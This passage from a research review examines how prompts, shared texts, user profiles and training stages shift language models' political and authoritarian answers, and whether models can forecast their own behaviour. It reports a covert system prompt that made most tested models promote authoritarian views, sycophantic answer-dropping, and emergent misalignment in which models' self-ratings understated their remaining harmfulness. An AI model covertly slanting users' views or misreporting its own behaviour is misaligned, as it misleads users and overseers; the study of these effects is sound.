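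Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos also argue that persona prompts work by exploiting a tendency to match the user's views, which they think models learn because companies train them to keep users engaged. But the prompts give an identity to the model, not the user, so a simpler explanation is that the model follows the prompt and answers as that person. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos are more convincing when they describe the results as a map of what a model has learned about how different groups think.

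### Why an earlier study found that models would not move

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, concluded that models trained to follow instructions could not be steered to the other side of the political spectrum. This seems to contradict the seven-point shifts above.

They gave 11 models 89 statements from the PCT and from a joint questionnaire of two long-running academic surveys, the European Values Study and the World Values Survey. Each statement came in three versions, one of them reworded to express the opposite position, and with ten different lead-ins. The models mostly answered in free text, which a classifier then sorted. For the statements associated with one political side, let A be the number of answers that agree, D the number that disagree and N the number that are neutral. The bias towards that side is

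Bias = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

and the overall score is

(Bias towards the right − Bias towards the left) / 2

so −1 is as far left as possible and +1 is as far right as possible. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, which gives a bias of 0.4 towards the left. If it agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its bias towards the right is −0.2, and its overall score is −0.3. A model that agrees with everything scores zero.

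The instruction-tuned models stayed on the left or near the centre whichever lead-in the researchers used. The lead-ins were phrases such as "Please give your opinion on the provided statement", or a remark that the user would be really happy to hear the model's opinion. None of them told the model to be a conservative. The experiment shows that these models keep their political side when the request is reworded, but it doesn't rule out that they would change sides if told to answer as someone else.

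The studies also define movement differently. Faulborn and colleagues looked at whether a model crossed the centre, while Bernardelle and colleagues measured how far it moved from its starting point. A small model that starts three points on the libertarian side and moves 1.4 points towards authoritarianism has moved only by the second definition. The models differ too. Faulborn's team used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral, and newer and larger models may be better at playing a role. I expect the difference in prompts to matter more, though.

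### Instructions from the operator

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, which comes before the user's first message and is normally hidden from the user. Models generally give it priority over what the user types. Einwiller and colleagues wrote a system prompt instructing the model to covertly promote authoritarian views, and gave it to the 17 models they had already tested without it.

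They measured the effect mainly on free-text answers to their 15 questionnaires, scored from −1 for full disagreement with authoritarian positions to +1 for full agreement. Fifteen of the 17 models became more authoritarian, and most went from disagreeing to agreeing. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash moved the furthest. The answers also became more extreme, especially Gemini's. YandexGPT 5 Lite, a small Russian model, showed no statistically detectable change, and Claude Haiku 4.5 became slightly less authoritarian, a statistically significant change. These two models were also the only exceptions on ordinary political writing tasks.

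Einwiller and colleagues conclude from the exceptions that developers can build in strong resistance to this kind of manipulation. Claude is better evidence for this than YandexGPT because they describe it as refusing outright, although refusals also make its small decrease hard to interpret. YandexGPT's answers didn't change, and the researchers don't know why. It might be that system prompts of any kind have little effect on it. Testing it with a harmless instruction, such as to answer every question in rhyme, would help show whether it resists authoritarian instructions in particular.

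The 15 models whose answers moved included the base version of Olmo 3, so a model can be steered without being trained to follow instructions. A text that opens with instructions to promote authoritarianism will probably continue with authoritarian arguments.

The result is important for someone worried about a government or company secretly slanting a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about the models' own attitudes, because a model that follows the instruction is doing what its operator told it to do.

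### A text that the user shares

In January 2026, the University of Miami and the Network Contagion Research Institute, a US organisation that studies online extremism, released a report on a less direct influence, which the researchers call "resonance". TRT Haber's *Araştırma*, a Turkish news story, dates the report to 22 January. NBC News Clone's *ChatGPT can embrace authoritarian ideas after just one prompt, researchers say*, a reformatted copy of an NBC News story, gives a longer account.

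In one of three experiments, researchers opened a new chat with GPT-5, pasted in either a whole opinion article or a passage as short as four sentences, and then asked how strongly ChatGPT agreed with a series of authoritarian statements. An article in favour of abolishing the police and capitalist governments made it agree significantly more with left-wing authoritarian statements, for example that the rich should lose their belongings. An article about the need for order, stability and forceful leadership more than doubled its agreement with right-wing authoritarian statements, for example that it is best to censor bad literature.

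A doubling is hard to interpret without the starting level. On a seven-point scale, a move from 1.5 to 3 doubles the score but is still disagreement. The researchers had asked more than 1,200 people the same questions the previous April. They write that ChatGPT sometimes went beyond what was typical of human subjects, which suggests that at least some of its final scores were high. But the comparison is only fair if those people had also read the articles, and the news story doesn't mention that they did.

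Another experiment tested whether the articles affected more than political answers. ChatGPT rated neutral faces as 7.9% more hostile after the left-wing article and 9.3% more hostile after the right-wing one. Joel Finkelstein, one of the report's lead authors, thinks this matters for any system that evaluates people, for instance in hiring.

The report had not been peer-reviewed when it came out. Ziang Xiao, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who was not involved, called it insightful but told NBC News that the sample was very small and that the team had tested only ChatGPT. He also pointed out that news articles can influence the answers of models that use a search engine.

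OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is objective by default and follows users' instructions within its safety rules, so the company would expect its answers to shift when someone pushes it towards a viewpoint. This reply doesn't quite fit the experiment, in which the user shared a text without explicitly telling ChatGPT to adopt its views. The experiment's result is closer to what OpenAI had found in its own tests a few months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), the company's models were nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. An article calling for the abolition of the police would presumably count as emotionally charged.

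The obvious explanation for resonance is that the model flatters the user by guessing what they believe and agreeing with it. Finkelstein rejects this, arguing that if ChatGPT were flattering users it would mirror every psychological trait, and it doesn't. His argument rules out only flattery that extends to every trait. Someone who pastes in a political article gives a strong hint about their politics but hardly any about how anxious or outgoing they are, so a flattering model might well mirror the politics alone. A better test would be to paste in the same article with a note that the user finds it appalling. If the model was only flattering the user, it should then agree with the article less than it did before.

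The face result is harder to explain as flattery, since the user never expressed a view about them. However, both articles may contain a lot of language about threats and enemies, which could make a hostile rating more likely whatever the article's politics. A vivid crime report with no political argument would be a useful control. Finkelstein's strongest claim, that the design of these systems makes radicalisation "inevitable", goes well beyond the evidence, because his team tested models from one company and did not vary their design.

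### What the model knows about the user

Most people don't assign a chatbot a political role or paste in a manifesto, but their earlier messages or a profile may still indicate some of their views. The question is whether the chatbot changes its own answers to suit the user.

A Brazilian team tested whether models' answers change with the user's politics, according to Agência FAPESP, the news agency of the São Paulo state research foundation. It questioned 21 models, including members of the GPT, Grok, Llama, Gemini and Gemma families, under three conditions: with no information about the user's politics, with a left-wing user and with a right-wing user. All 21 changed their answers, to varying degrees. Zanoni Dias, a computer scientist at the University of Campinas, says models may adopt the user's perspective on controversial subjects such as public safety and social welfare.

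Evidence about elections suggests the same but is less settled. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reports on an MIT project whose researchers warn voters not to treat chatbots as neutral but stress that it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, describes a study that found that chatbots were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they associated with particular candidates changed over time. This complicates comparisons between users, because two people who ask on different days may get different answers for reasons unrelated to who they are.

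In Bernardelle's study, a typical character without a political label landed only 0.8 to 1.6 points from the model's average position, which gives some idea of how much a weak hint can do. Characters connected with history tended to land further left, and those connected with business further right. The differences were concentrated in a limited set of statements, such as those about treating water and land as commodities. Some descriptions still mention politics outright, such as that of a socialist historian from Oxford, so occupation and interests alone probably account for less than the full difference. Bernardelle and colleagues treat their personas as a form of personalisation, but they had the model answer as each character, whereas a user profile describes the person asking.

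### A default attitude or no attitude at all

These results could mean that a model has no political attitude of its own and gives whatever answer best continues the prompt. They could also mean that it has a default attitude, which shows when the prompt contains nothing political and which a strong enough context can override.

The first reading fits base models quite well. In Faulborn's study, the base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing with one lead-in and strongly right-wing with another, although the estimates were imprecise because many of the base models' answers were unusable. The instruction-tuned models did not switch sides between lead-ins.

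Finished models behave more as if they have a default political position. In Bernardelle's study, models answered as 200,000 PersonaHub characters with varied jobs and interests, and the answers stayed mostly in the libertarian left. The study found the same broad pattern with 20,000 characters from a different collection. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because PersonaHub, which wasn't designed to represent a real population, contains many people who would hold such views.

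The large shifts under political labels are weak evidence against a model having default attitudes. Most people could fill in an authoritarianism scale as they imagine a fascist would, and their answers would show what they think about fascists, not whether they are fascists. Similarly, a model that scores as authoritarian under the label "right-authoritarian" has shown that it knows what the label means. The resonance result has weaker evidence behind it but is more of a challenge to the idea of a default, because the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it agreed with the statements itself and did not give it a role.

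One experiment that could help separate these readings is to build characters from real survey respondents, whose answers are known. If a left-leaning default carries over into role-play, both conservative and liberal characters should answer to the left of the real people. If the model relies on stereotypes, conservative characters should be too conservative and liberal ones too liberal. The overshoot in the Ethics Engine looks like stereotyping, but a prompt for an extreme conservative may be strong enough to hide any default.

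Another test is to give a model two equally forceful articles, one for strong leadership and one against it. If the model has a default, its score should return to roughly what it was before it read either article. A model that only continues its prompt might instead end up halfway between the two articles or follow whichever came last.

Researchers could also have a model read an article, then ask it what the article argues, how the author would answer the questionnaire, and how the model itself would answer. If only its answers for the author change, the model is distinguishing them from its own. If both sets of answers move together, the article has changed the model's own answers, at least while the text remains in the conversation.

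## Whether models can predict their own answers and how they change

A model whose answers change with the prompt could still give useful self-reports if it could predict how they would change. To test this, a researcher describes a prompt to the model, such as an article calling for forceful leadership, and asks what it would score on an authoritarianism scale after reading it. In a separate conversation, the researcher gives the model the article and the scale, then compares the score with the prediction. The conversations must be separate because a model that has just predicted its score may choose answers to match.

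No published study seems to have run this test on an authoritarianism scale or any other political questionnaire. But researchers have run closely related tests on grammar, ethical dilemmas and several kinds of misbehaviour, which provide a fair amount of indirect evidence.

### What a forecast has to beat

Suppose a model is given a prompt with nothing political in it and scores 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most authoritarian. A researcher then tries four other prompts. The numbers in this table are invented.

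| Prompt | Actual score | Model's own forecast | Second model's forecast | "No change" forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article calling for forceful leadership | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Instruction to answer as a retired general | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| News story about a burglary | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Instruction to answer very briefly | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Average error | | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

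The model's forecast is much more accurate than the "no change" forecast, mostly because it predicted a higher score when playing a general. Anyone who has used a chatbot would expect that, and the second model predicted it too. The second model's forecast was also closer overall, even though it had no access to the first model's internals. The first model's forecast therefore shows only that it has some general knowledge of how models respond to prompts.

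If the first model predicted its own answers more accurately than the second model did, it would seem to have used information about itself that the second lacked, which researchers call privileged access. This inference is only fair if the second model is about as capable and gets the same information, including the neutral score and any record of the first model's past answers. The actual scores also need to be averaged over several runs and wordings, or chance variation will make even a perfect forecaster look inaccurate.

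Some models deny having political views, which makes it harder to ask them to predict their own answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked directly, replies that it doesn't hold views on political orientation. A researcher could instead ask which of two prompts would give the higher score, which a model can answer without claiming to hold an opinion.

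### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the comparison with a second model in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict a property of their own reply to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would pick the option that brings in more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. At first, their predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer.

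The team then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task it had not trained on. GPT-4o's average accuracy in predicting itself rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The team also fine-tuned a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o is generally the stronger model.

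In another experiment, Binder and colleagues altered a model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about that behaviour, and the model's predictions about itself changed to match. The method failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

They suggest that a model may do this by self-simulation, internally working out the answer it would give and then reading off the property. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, accepts that self-simulation would count as privileged access, since another model can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt.

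The weak point is the choice of second model. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly just because the two are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test around this problem, using 21 open models and no extra training. For each pair of sentences S₁ and S₂ they measured a model's preference directly, from the probabilities it assigns:

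ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and called the preference in its answer ΔMeta. If model A has privileged access, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows model B's ΔDirect. This should hold even when B is almost a copy of A, as with some of their models, which differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

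Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched the probabilities of near-copies about as well as they matched its own. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and the study found no additional effect when the answers and probabilities came from the same model.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Binder's models also did poorly before training, and Song's team didn't train any models, so training might be able to create privileged access. But Song's result means that a model predicting itself better than an unrelated model does is only weak evidence of such access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models predict themselves better than other models do because the predictor and the model being predicted have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show that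 models are aware of their own processing. A test of whether a model can forecast its own political answers would best compare it with a close relative, such as another version of the same model.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a more positive result without fine-tuning models to predict themselves. On tasks such as predicting a given word of a model's reply, models predicted themselves better than peer models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the peers ranged from Llama to Gemini, so the same objection applies.

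In one of their tasks, Naphade and colleagues give the model an ethical dilemma with two options and record how often it picks each after reasoning at length. They also ask it to predict that choice without reasoning and, separately, to answer the dilemma at once, which gives something like a "no change" baseline. They compare these using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p / q), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. GPT-5.2's prediction was much closer to its reasoned choice than its immediate answer was.

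So GPT-5.2 could anticipate, to some degree, how reflection would change its answers. A simpler explanation is that asking what it would decide after careful thought may have prompted a more careful answer. The team's analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, points this way. That model spread its attention over more of the dilemma when it had to predict its choice, which the team thinks leads to a broader analysis.

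### Predicting a general tendency

A model's authoritarianism score is harder to predict than a single answer because it adds up many answers. The model could compute internally whether it would agree with one statement. To predict its total score after reading an article, it would have to do this for twenty or more statements at once, or else represent the total directly as a fact about itself.

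In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict how their own behaviour varies across conditions. They used nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model drops a correct answer in that subject when the user pushes back. They asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean that they don't track it.

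| Information available | Forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other conditions | A separate model, about the first | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
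| The exact test questions | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | 0.35 |

Giving models more information improved their forecasts, but wording the question about "you" did not. A model's forecasts of its own behaviour matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. Averaging the other models' behaviour, without using any forecasts, gave a correlation of 0.53 with the model's actual behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about such assistants, but hardly any knowledge of how they themselves differ from other models.

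In some evaluations, models had almost nothing distinctive about themselves to predict. They mostly found the same academic subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation in that evaluation was specific to a model. But in tests of whether a model with access to tools breaks company policy, the figure was about 97%, and self-forecasts did little better there. One result leaves some room for self-knowledge. Forecasts made with the exact questions still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with what the model did, after controlling for other models' behaviour. The researchers warn that careful reading of the questions could also explain this.

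Frontier models were no better at describing themselves than small ones, although the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a modest improvement.

Naming the model changed how high the forecasts were. When a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. If models treat authoritarianism as a fault, they will probably understate their future authoritarianism scores too.

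Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour could help it predict that behaviour, but in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments the training also changed the behaviour. The model's self-descriptions then partly matched how it had behaved before the training. A developer who trained a chatbot to predict its authoritarianism score could have the same problem, and would have to give it the scale again after every round of training.

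Of existing studies, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) comes closest to having models forecast how a prompt will change their answers. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how their behaviour would differ if the prompt changed. Both improved a lot, but each model also learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. This suggests that a model can learn from examples how its answers will change, and that another model can learn this just as well from the same examples.

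*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides contrary evidence from models' explanations. It reports that a model's explanation of its own answers helps an outside predictor anticipate its behaviour more than another model's explanation does, even when the other model is stronger. Part of this advantage could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also had the advantage. Explaining an answer already given is easier than forecasting one under a prompt the model hasn't seen, so this result may be compatible with the poor forecasts.

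### Models that describe what training did to them

Training can change a model more lastingly than a prompt can, and models sometimes describe such changes correctly. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) used this effect to test whether models' self-descriptions change along with their behaviour.

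They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Then they trained the same models again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they sent the model 320 provocative requests, drew ten replies to each, and had another model score the most harmful one. They also had the model rate itself in four formats. In one format, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, and only its choice of language indicated whether it rated itself harmless or harmful.

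Before any of this training, the models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and their self-ratings were near zero. The table shows the results after training, averaged over the three model sizes.

| Latest training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
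| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is far better than any result in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, but the task was much easier. A model could do well here just by detecting that it had become broadly harmful, whereas their models had to predict in which situations they would misbehave more.

The trivia results are also less reassuring than the correlation suggests. Retraining cut self-rated harmfulness by more than three-quarters but measured harmfulness by only about two-fifths. The full-size model largely recovered, from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller ones stayed much more harmful than their self-ratings indicated. Some of the gap may come from scoring the worst of ten replies, which can remain bad after the typical reply has improved. A developer relying on the self-ratings would still have thought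 the small models were nearly back to normal.

In the part of their study closest to political attitudes, Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models a 36-statement questionnaire on six moral concerns, including respect for authority, and had them rate themselves on the same six. After training on wrong trivia answers, both the questionnaire scores and the self-ratings moved away from the original model's moral profile. After training on insecure code, the scores and self-ratings sometimes moved in opposite directions, which the researchers attribute partly to ambiguous statements in the questionnaire.

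A model may not need introspection to rate itself accurately, as the team acknowledges. Training on wrong answers and insecure code could push it towards playing a malicious character, and malicious characters in books and films often say that they are malicious. The model would then learn the self-description along with the behaviour, and its self-rating would be accurate only because the character's description of itself happened to be true.

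Vaugrante and colleagues reply that the self-ratings followed measured behaviour and went back down after retraining. But the character explanation also predicts this, because retraining on correct answers would bring back the ordinary helpful assistant character, which describes itself as harmless. This explanation may even fit the small models better, because if their self-descriptions returned to normal while much of the harmful behaviour remained, those descriptions can't have come from close inspection of the behaviour.

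Separating the two explanations would require training a model on a character whose self-description is false. Many rulers, for example, have jailed their opponents while calling themselves democrats, and a model fine-tuned on their speeches might pick up both the policies and the label. If it then agreed with authoritarian statements but described itself as a democrat, its self-report would have come from the character. If it called itself authoritarian, that would be much stronger evidence of self-knowledge than the villain experiments provide. Researchers have shifted models' politics with narrow fine-tuning, but none seem to have then asked such a model to describe its new leaning and checked whether the answer is right.

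### What to expect from a political forecast

Models describe their politics when researchers press them. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, asked seven models to rank five moral principles by importance in their own ethical reasoning. All seven put care first, fairness second and authority fourth or fifth.

The seven rankings are so alike that each would describe the other six models about as well as its own, so they are not evidence that a model knows its own politics in particular. They also describe a present outlook, and Neuman and colleagues did not ask how the rankings would change under another prompt.

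The general evidence suggests that models should beat a "no change" forecast when a prompt openly assigns a political identity, because general knowledge is enough to predict the effect. They will probably do worse with an article or a news story, where the effect is less obvious and less flattering to predict. A closely related model should forecast a model's answers about as well as the model itself.

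The covert system prompt that Einwiller's team wrote would be a good test case because it made 15 of 17 models more authoritarian. Someone who knew nothing about the models could predict that outcome for all of them and be right 15 times. To show self-knowledge, the models would have to predict the exceptions correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have to predict that it would resist the instruction, and Gemini 3 Flash that it would follow it. If both predicted that they would resist, Claude's correct answer would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

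It is usually simpler to apply the prompt and give the model the questionnaire than to ask it to predict its answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a stricter standard for privileged access, which requires a self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same resources or fewer. A questionnaire takes few resources to run, so a political self-forecast would rarely meet that standard.

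### How well voters do

People are not very good at predicting changes in their own attitudes either. In *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001), interviewers telephoned registered voters in Pennsylvania in August 1996 and again in October, during the presidential campaign. The 163 people who completed both interviews rated Bill Clinton, Bob Dole, welfare reform, the importance of the environment and the problem they considered most important, each from 0 to 100. In August they also estimated the chance that each rating would move by at least ten points in the next two months.

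About half of the ratings on each topic moved that far, although between 68% and 82% of respondents, depending on the topic, had thought a change unlikely. About 56% of the predictions were right. By the totals that Lowenthal and Loewenstein report, predicting "no change" for everyone would have been right about half the time, so the voters did better by only six or seven percentage points. Even those who correctly expected a change seldom knew its direction.

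Some of the movement in voters' ratings may have been noise, because a person who gives a candidate 60 one day might say 50 the next without having changed their mind. Researchers can reduce this noise with models by asking the same question many times. The voters' task was also harder in one way, because they had to guess what two months of campaigning would bring, while a model in the test is told which prompt is coming.

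The study had nobody else predict the voters' changes, so it can't show whether the voters had privileged access to their own attitudes. A pollster who knew their August ratings, and how much such ratings usually move, might have predicted the changes just as well.

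## How the standard training stages change the answers

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes Olmo 3's training text and the model as it stood after each main training stage. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained first on a broad collection of web text and then on a smaller, better-filtered one, followed by supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. One research team has counted the political content of the training text, and Einwiller's team gave its authoritarianism tests to the model at four points in training. Together, the two studies are the closest thing to a stage-by-stage record of how a model's political answers form, but they cover only one small model.

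### The politics of the training text

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues drew large random samples from six sets of training text, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two mid-sized language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most neutral documents weren't about politics.

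| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
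| Olmo 3 preference data | DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Very little of the text takes a political side, but the text that does leans left overall in every set. The post-training sets contain less political text than the pre-training sets, and it leans left much more heavily. The true skew may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. A rough check that used only the known leanings of news outlets also found a left lean in the three pre-training sets that could be tested.

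The paper doesn't explain why the example conversations are so one-sided. It may be because developers often have existing chatbots write such examples, which would pass those chatbots' leanings on to the new model.

A left-leaning document might be about anything from rent to whaling, so Ceron and colleagues also had a model judge whether the political documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. With S supporting documents and O opposing ones, the stance of a data set on a policy is

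(S − O) / (S + O)

so 60 documents in favour and 40 against give 0.2. They measured the models' own stances with the 239 voting-advice statements from Ceron's earlier study, putting each statement in 72 versions and drawing 30 answers to each.

Across the eight policies, the Olmo 3 base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with those in Dolma 3 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.99). The correlation was 0.96 with the example conversations after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 with the preference data after DPO. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88. Only Pythia's correlation, 0.66, was not statistically significant, and Pythia gave many invalid answers. Olmo took the same side at every stage, for example favouring environmental protection and opposing a liberal economic policy. The researchers conclude that the answers already match the data by the end of pre-training.

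That conclusion seems right about the direction of Olmo's answers, but it doesn't establish what caused them. The stances in the four pre-training sets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so Olmo's answers would presumably match The Pile nearly as well as they match Olmo's own training text. All the sets probably reflect what people write in English on the internet, so the correlation can't show that any particular collection, or any choice by its curators, made the difference. Ceron and colleagues are clear that they have found an association. Showing a cause takes an experiment that changes the training text, as studies of deliberate political fine-tuning do.

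Law and order is again an exception. The stance on it was the weakest of any issue in almost every data set, and Olmo's answers on it were weak at every stage. This may partly reflect who writes about the issue. Left-leaning documents in the samples were more often about minority rights, renewable energy or affordable housing, while right-leaning ones were more often about taxes, Christianity, guns and law enforcement. A collection that leans left overall could still teach a model fairly balanced, or even right-leaning, views on policing.

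The preference data contained a clearer position on law and order than most of the other sets, yet Olmo's answers on it remained weak after DPO. This can happen because DPO trains a model on the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one. If both answers call for longer prison sentences, the pair teaches the model very little about sentencing. Counting the political documents in a preference data set therefore doesn't show which way the data pushes the model.

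### Why a base model can look moderate

Earlier evidence that post-training makes models left-wing usually came from comparing base models with finished ones. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots and five base models, and found that most of the chatbots were left of centre but the base models were not. He called the base-model result inconclusive because those models answered the questions so incoherently. *Only a Little to the Left*, by Faulborn and colleagues, also found that instruction-tuned models were generally further left than base models, but many of the base models' answers were again unusable.

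Incoherent answers do more than widen the error bars, because they also pull the average towards the score that random answering would get. Let m be the score a model would have if it always answered according to its leaning, e the share of its answers that are random, and c the average score of a random answer. The measured score is then

S = (1 − e)m + ec

Suppose a model has a political leaning of 2 on a scale where random answers average 0. If 80% of its answers are random, it scores 0.4 and looks like a centrist. If post-training then teaches it to follow the question format, so that only 10% of its answers are random, it scores 1.8. A researcher would report a shift of 1.4 points, although the leaning never changed.

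The problem is worse when the answers that ignore the statement favor one option, because c, the score those answers would give on their own, may then be far from the middle. Suppose a base model has a libertarian leaning of −3 on the social axis of the Political Compass Test (PCT), but picks the first option half the time regardless of the statement. Always picking the first option scores +4.36, so the model scores about +0.7, which is slightly authoritarian. If post-training removes only this habit, the score drops to −3, and training appears to have made an authoritarian model libertarian even though its leaning has not changed.

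Researchers can estimate e by asking about each statement and its negation. If either answer is a coin toss, the pair will contradict itself half the time, and if neither is, it never will. The share of contradictory pairs is therefore

d = [1 − (1 − e)²] / 2

With e at 0.8, d is 0.48, and with e at 0.1 it is about 0.10. Once e is known, a researcher can calculate the leaning as m = (S − ec) / (1 − e), but when e is large, dividing by 1 − e magnifies any error in the measured score. At e = 0.8, an error of 0.2 points in the score becomes an error of a full point in the leaning, so the researcher would need 25 times as many answers to estimate the leaning as precisely as for a model that never answers at random. The calculation also requires the random answers to be unrelated to each other, which a habit of always agreeing would violate.

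The pattern across issues is a better guide to a model's leaning, because random answers shrink its stances on all the policies by about the same factor. Stances of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 might become 0.1, −0.06 and 0.04, but their correlation with anything else stays the same. The correlation of 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model is therefore fairly convincing evidence that it has a real leaning despite the noise in its answers. The base model also had a statistically significant stance on six of the eight policies.

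The correlation also can't show why a stance grows stronger, because less noise and firmer opinions would both multiply every stance by more than one. Ceron and colleagues attribute the base models' weak stances to trouble following instructions, which amounts to the noise explanation. But training on example conversations that lean left by six to one could well strengthen the leaning too. For Olmo, Ceron and colleagues' results do rule out the explanation that the base model has no political leaning and acquires one in post-training. Rozado's comparison can't confirm that explanation or rule it out.

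### Olmo 3 on the authoritarianism tests

Einwiller and colleagues ran all the AuAu tests on the four versions of Olmo 3 7B. The table shows the authoritarian response rate as a percentage, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking an option | 43.1 (38.2–48.2) | 51.3 (47.1–55.3) | 51.6 (48.5–54.2) | 52.9 (50.1–55.5) | 44.7 |
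| Free text | 24.8 (11.2–48.3) | 42.9 (26.6–88.6) | 34.3 (20.6–66.0) | 30.6 (18.6–62.7) | – |
| Scenarios | 33.4 (15.7–52.8) | 26.7 (22.2–31.5) | 24.2 (21.3–27.2) | 24.9 (22.5–27.5) | 40.0 |
| Ordinary writing tasks | 2.5 (1.2–5.2) | 1.2 (0.4–2.7) | 1.5 (0.6–3.3) | 1.4 (0.5–3.0) | – |

When Olmo had to pick an option, its rate of authoritarian answers rose by about eight points after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed in later training stages. Taken at face value, this means that teaching Olmo to be an assistant made it more authoritarian, which would be surprising because the example conversations used for fine-tuning are so left-leaning and socially liberal.

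Einwiller's team argues that readers should compare these rates with zero, not chance, since someone who rejects authoritarianism would disagree with every authoritarian statement. That is sensible for a finished model but wrong for a base model, because the base version's interval contains 44.7, the rate for picking options at random.

Random answering could explain most of the rise from the base model to the final model, and perhaps all of it. If the leaning never changed and the final model's 52.9 were the true value for all four versions, the base model would score between 52.9, with no random answers, and 44.7, with only random answers. A score of 48.2, the top of its interval, would require about 57% random answers. The researchers ran each questionnaire ten times and recorded how often a model repeated its most common answer to a statement. The average was 48% for the base version,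 65% after supervised fine-tuning, 78% after DPO and 81% for the final model. On the one questionnaire with only two options, the base model repeated itself 75% of the time. Entirely random answers would give about 62%, and a model that answered roughly half the statements at random would score close to 75%.

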